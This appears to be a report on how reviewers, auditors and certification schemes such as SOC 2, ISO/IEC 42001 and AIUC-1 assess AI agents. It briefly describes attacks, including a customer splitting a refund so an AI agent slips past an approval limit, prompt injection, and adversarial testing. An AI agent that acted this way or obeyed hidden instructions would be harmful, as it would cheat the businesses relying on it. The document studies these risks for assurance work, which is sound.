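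*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Besides similar training, it lists possible causes such as overly literal readings of the criteria, unwritten conventions, and reluctance to give top marks. The data can't separate these causes. If unclear criteria are causing the errors, rewriting them would help more than buying another model.

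The cause also affects whether a larger panel is worth having. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two. Any two would both miss 4.9 percent of faults. If the correlation comes from faults that no such reviewer can see, nine reviewers would still all miss 4.6 percent. If faults simply vary in difficulty, all nine would miss only 0.9 percent. Results from pairs of reviewers look the same in both cases, so a company would have to test at least three together to tell which case applies.

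Kohli tried to allow for question difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every model.

### Blind spots that people share

Human reviewers are not independent of each other either. They often have the same training and deadlines, and they tend to skip the same tedious material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had examined the code behind a paper, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it.

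Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. But the human panels were simulated by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 that people had given to each question. This method can't show whether the same people tend to go wrong on the same questions, so the comparison probably overstates people's advantage.

A person and an AI system may review work better together than two people or two AI systems would, because they are likely to miss different things. That advantage shrinks if the person reads the AI's conclusion first. The FRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and suggests that reviewers may form their own view of some or all of the work and compare it with the AI's. An auditor could list the main risks in a set of board minutes before reading the AI's summary.

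### The weakest axis as the grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest of the three grades because someone who wants an undeserved clean report can attack whichever axis is weakest. This is a good reason to worry about a 0 on any axis when fraud is possible, but it is less convincing for honest mistakes, where strength on one axis can partly make up for weakness on another.

In their own model, reviewers with the same overall grade can differ widely in the faults they find, because the overall grade is the lowest of three. An internal team that uses different technology and the strongest evidence gets 1 for control, 3 for components and 3 for evidence, so its overall grade is 1. A regulator's auditor who relies on the provider's logs gets 3, 3 and 1, which also gives an overall grade of 1. The internal team finds and reports 51.6 percent of the type of fault it handles worst, while the regulator's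 auditor finds none, because some faults leave no trace in those logs.

The internal team also does better than a review with a 2 on every axis, which scores 45.8 percent. Yet Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for high-risk systems would accept that review and reject the internal team's. These percentages depend on the same kind of assumptions as the 5.9 percent, so they show that the rule can undervalue a partly independent review, but not how often it does. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the problem and require reports to give all three grades.

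Their model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer from another company that raises 500 unfounded concerns for every real fault might get a high grade and still be useless, because the people investigating the concerns would soon stop reading them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for a reviewer's false-alarm rate as well as its ability to detect faults, where someone has measured its performance.

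## Assurance reports on AI agents today: criteria and evidence

A company that buys an AI agent can rarely read the vendor's run records or choose the reviewers. Instead, it usually receives a report or certificate from an outside firm. The assurance schemes available in 2026 differ in what the firm examines, which rules it measures the agent against, and what it accepts as evidence.

### Suitable criteria

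An auditor measures a subject against criteria, and for an AI agent someone has to choose or write them. The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics. In the hypothetical examples below, the bicycle wholesaler runs an agent that pays refunds.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Criterion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps the report's readers make decisions | "The agent replies within two seconds", when readers want to know whether refunds are correct |
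| Completeness | Leaves out nothing that could change those decisions | Rules for refunds the agent pays, but none for refunds it wrongly refuses |
| Reliability | Lets different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | "The agent's refunds are fair" |
| Neutrality | Free from bias | A set of test cases that the vendor picked because the agent passes them |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the result means | A score from a formula that nobody has published |

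An auditor can't judge whether evidence is relevant until the criteria are fixed. If the criterion is that the agent pays no refund above $200 without a manager's approval, the auditor needs records of the payments and approvals. If the criterion is that the agent treats customers the same whether they write in Spanish or English, the auditor needs the outcomes for each language, and the approvals are nearly useless.

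The criteria also determine how much evidence is enough. Sixty tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 4.9 percent, which is low enough if the criterion allows a rate of 5 percent but not if it allows only 1 percent. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of EY points out that an AI system for booking holidays and one for heart surgery need very different tolerances.

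In the same article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes how the vendor first considers its own risks, which later helps to determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". This is a concern because a vendor that helps to choose the criteria can avoid those its agent would fail. Fixing an auditable claim in advance stops the vendor from changing the claim after seeing the results, but the vendor can still choose one that is easy to meet.

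### Assurance, certification and agreed-upon procedures

A practitioner who gives reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, for example that the agent followed the refund policy in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner words the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the agent broke the policy.

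Readers can easily mistake the second statement for the first. If the practitioner mainly interviewed the team that runs the agent, a violation was unlikely to come to the practitioner's attention. The description of the work therefore matters more in a limited assurance report than in any other kind.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps the client has agreed to and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For example, the practitioner might check 50 refunds above $200 and report finding a manager's approval for 48 of them. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the two missing approvals are serious and whether checking 50 refunds was enough.

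A certification body issues a certificate only when a product, a person or a management system meets the requirements of a standard, and the certificate usually expires after a fixed period. A SOC 2 report is an assurance report. Companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but the Journal of Accountancy podcast explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report may contain a qualified opinion and a list of failed tests, so a vendor can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report even if the opinion is bad.

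### Design, operation and behaviour

Suppose the wholesaler's payment software blocks any refund above $200 until a manager approves it. An auditor can test the design of this control, meaning whether the block would prevent improper refunds if it worked as intended, and its operation, meaning whether it actually worked over a period such as January to December.

Neither test shows how the agent behaves. A customer might persuade it to pay a $600 refund as three payments of $200, none of which the software would block. To find out whether this works, someone has to try it on the agent or search the records for past cases. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects assurance on what an AI system does to be more common at companies that develop such systems, and assurance on governance to be more common at companies that use them. That would leave a gap, because the wholesaler connects the agent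 to its own payment software, a combination the developer may never have tested.

### Four schemes that examine controls, systems or compliance

SOC 2 is the report that US business customers most often request from software vendors. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria and gives reasonable assurance. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), a Type I report covers the design and implementation of controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers their operation over a period. Auditors accept evidence such as logs, support tickets, access reviews, and approval records.

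The criteria fall into five categories, of which only security is compulsory. Processing integrity, the category closest to whether an agent's output is correct, is optional. A Type II report on security alone can be good evidence that only authorised engineers changed an agent's instructions, but not that the instructions produce correct refunds.

IDW PS 861, which the German institute of auditors issued in March 2023, deals more directly with the AI system. It builds on ISAE 3000 and covers voluntary examinations outside the audit of the accounts. The company's managers describe the AI system, and the auditor examines it against criteria for ethics and law, traceability, IT security and performance. As with SOC 2, the examination can cover adequacy on one date or effectiveness over a period.

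Because performance is one of the criteria, the auditor may need to look at test results as well as policies. But performance means little until the company sets a target, so the report's quality depends heavily on the managers' description. A refund agent could meet a target of 95 percent correct answers and still give one customer in 20 a wrong answer.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, the policies and routines for assessing, monitoring and correcting its use of AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements specific to AI. The certification body reviews the organisation's documents, then visits to check whether the organisation follows them. The certificate lasts three years, during which the certification body returns for surveillance audits, normally every year.

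The evidence therefore concerns the design and operation of the management system, not of any particular agent. For example, one control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems should record event logs, and they must do so at least while they are in use. A certification body can check that the logs exist. But the control doesn't require anyone besides the audited party to write them, so they may have all the weaknesses of other records that the audited party writes. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not display the certification body's mark in a way that suggests its product is certified.

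The EU's audits of very large online platforms come closest to treating an algorithm as something auditors must gather evidence about. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets the rules for these audits, defines audit evidence as covering interviews, documents, data from IT systems and the results of tests, including checks of algorithmic systems. The regulation also requires reasonable assurance and uses the accountants' concepts of inherent, control and detection risk.

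One duty in the Act is to offer users a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. An auditor could read the policy, interview the engineers, and then test the system's behaviour by switching profiling off on two accounts with very different histories and checking whether their recommendations still differ because of those histories. Other duties, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, make poor criteria because two competent auditors could examine the same measures and disagree. The rules cover large platforms and search engines, so most AI agents fall outside them.

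| Scheme | Subject | Design of controls | Operation over time | System's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Vendor's controls | Yes | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Vendor's controls | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, through the controls |
| IDW PS 861 | A described AI system | Yes | Only in an effectiveness examination | Partly, through the performance criterion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Yes | Yes, at intervals | No |
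| EU platform audit | Compliance with the Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the auditor tests an algorithm |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and its controls | Yes | Partly, through a yearly audit | Yes, in tests at least every quarter |

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, the last scheme in the table, is the only one designed for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

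The type of evidence depends on the control. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements to draw up a risk classification, test the system internally before deployment, and install safeguards against harmful output. A document can satisfy the first requirement, and the vendor's own test records can satisfy the second. Somebody has to attack the agent to find out whether the safeguards work. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

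Schellman, an accounting firm and the first auditor AIUC authorised under the standard, describes how a vendor gets certified. AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps, then tests the agent against adversarial scenarios such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Finally, an auditor assesses whether the evidence shows conformity with the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, which audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

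Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, not as a consultant. That is a safeguard for its part of the work, but AIUC, which issues the certificate, helps vendors prepare. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems because a body that has advised a client would later be judging its own advice.

### One certificate: Fieldguide's agents

Fieldguide sells audit firms software that includes AI agents to help with their work. On 6 May 2026 it announced that the agents had earned an AIUC-1 certificate. According to Bramwell's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), Schellman conducted the certification, which "validates" that the agents operate safely in high-stakes work for accounting firms. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report.

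Usually, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman, the accounting firm, collects evidence about the controls and writes the audit report. The strongest evidence about the agents' behaviour therefore came from AIUC, although a reader could easily conclude that the accounting firm had attacked the agents and found them safe.

Together, the three documents support fairly modest conclusions. The SOC 2 report bears on whether Fieldguide's general controls worked over a period, and the ISO certificate on how the company manages AI. The AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that the agents handled AIUC's scenarios well enough to pass when AIUC tested them, and that Schellman found the required controls.

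Fieldguide's chief technology officer went further and said that AIUC-1 certifies the traceability, human oversight and guardrails at the core of the agents. Schellman's audit could support much of this if it examined those controls. An AIUC co-founder claimed that auditors can now confidently certify large numbers of agents as "safe to deploy for enterprises". No set of scenarios could support a claim that broad, because "safe" is not defined here and each customer's data and tools are different. A certificate also cannot establish what the agents did on a particular audit in June. An audit firm would need run records for that and, preferably, a second writer.

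The announcement doesn't give the version of the agents, the number of tests they failed or the mark they needed to pass. A later certificate shows why such figures matter. When KPMG (2026) had its aIQ Capture platform certified in August, it announced more than 900 technical tests. CFO Dive reports that the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities, which doesn't rule out minor ones.

Suppose the platform passed all 900 tests. If these had been a random sample of real use, the failure rate would be below about 0.33 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the tests covered several kinds of failure. If 300 concerned prompt injection, the upper limit for that failure rate would be 1 percent. Attackers also don't pick their messages at random, and one who finds a message that works can send it again to every customer.

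Sensiba, another firm that audits under AIUC-1, says AIUC updates the standard every quarter. This keeps the criteria up to date with new attacks, but it also means Fieldguide and KPMG may have passed different versions. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, auditors would also check that significant changes trigger a new assessment. Without that trigger, if Fieldguide gave its agents a new tool the week after a test, customers could wait up to three months for relevant evidence.

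### Who profits from the certificate

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, authorises the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor chooses its own auditor and also decides what counts as an agent, because AIUC-1 doesn't define the term.

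AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had. Its strength depends on how many certified vendors buy insurance, how much of the risk AIUC keeps, and which harms the policies cover. An insurer can also make money from a risky agent by charging a higher premium, whereas a customer who relies on the certificate just bears the risk.

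The two announcements show some commercial ties. Fieldguide holds the AIUC-1 certificate and also sells software that auditors can use to carry out AIUC-1 audits. KPMG is joining the group of security executives that helps to shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of a "broader assurance relationship" with the firm. These ties don't show that anyone made the tests easier. But the wholesaler's auditor would want to know about such ties before relying on an outside expert, and a buyer should consider them before relying on these announcements.

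Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA's backing partly answers the complaint that AIUC vouches for its own standard, but it does not by itself separate the testing from the insurance.

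### Fast SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is older but has its own problem with evidence. Software companies now sell tools that connect to a client's systems, collect settings and documents, and show on a dashboard which controls appear to be in place. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* says that such tools have made the work more efficient, but that promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about the reports' credibility.

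The tools can check the settings of every server each day, while an auditor might look at 25 servers once. But the auditor may wrongly accept the dashboard in place of testing. If a vendor has 15 cloud accounts and connects only 12 to the tool, every light can be green while the other three accounts have no protection. The auditor therefore has to test the dashboard too, as with the clerk's payment report. A green light may also mean only that someone uploaded a policy, which is not evidence that anyone followed it.

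The company that sells the tool may also recommend the auditor. An auditor who gets 50 clients a year from one such company has a reason not to question its data. The Journal of Accountancy lists referrals, advertising, conflicts of interest and audit evidence among the ethical problems that arise with these companies.

### Proposed changes to the evidence and the criteria

The AICPA is revising both the criteria and the rules for conducting examinations. In February 2026 its Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to the attestation standards, which accountants follow in SOC 2 examinations. The draft adds guidance on judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and brings parts of the examination standard closer to the rules for auditing accounts. Bright Defense counted 23 responses by the June deadline. The new rules would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029,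 which is slow given how quickly the tools have spread.

The second proposal, from October, addresses the criticism that the SOC 2 criteria don't mention evidence specific to AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions. Points of focus are characteristics that an auditor may consider when judging whether a vendor meets a criterion. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

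*The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the draft reduces the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and that, by one count, AI appears in 17 of them. The draft doesn't create a separate AI category, and the AICPA is still preparing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and promises to help clients comply with SOC 2 "in weeks, not months", but the description of the draft is careful.

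This is an improvement, but a limited one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that under the current criteria a company's controls need not address every point of focus, and the same would be true of the new ones. An auditor could consider prompt manipulation and accept the vendor's policy on it without ever sending the agent a hostile message. The timetable makes this more likely, because auditors who don't adopt the new evidence rules early could apply the new AI points under the old rules for almost a year and a half.

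The AICPA also wants to change how vendors describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). For an agent, this description could be the most useful part of the report if it had to name the model, the tools and the actions the agent can take without approval. Customers could then at least check whether the auditor had examined the agent they are about to use.

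AIUC made a similar request in its comments to the Financial Stability Board, asking for examples of the evidence and decision records that financial institutions should expect when an AI system needs closer independent review.

Internationally, the IAASB is still deciding whether it needs to act on AI assurance. In June 2026 it discussed adding AI and cybersecurity assurance to its Technology Catalog, the list of technology matters it monitors. Its staff are also studying which kinds of assurance engagement are emerging worldwide and which standards practitioners use for them. Their final report, with recommendations, is due at the board's December 2026 meeting.

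The study covers controls at service organisations and "one-to-many" reports, in which one practitioner's report serves many readers. One-to-many reports are particularly relevant to AI agents because a vendor may give the same report to a bicycle wholesaler that lets the agent pay refunds and to a hospital that lets it book appointments. Criteria that are complete for one may omit what matters most to the other.
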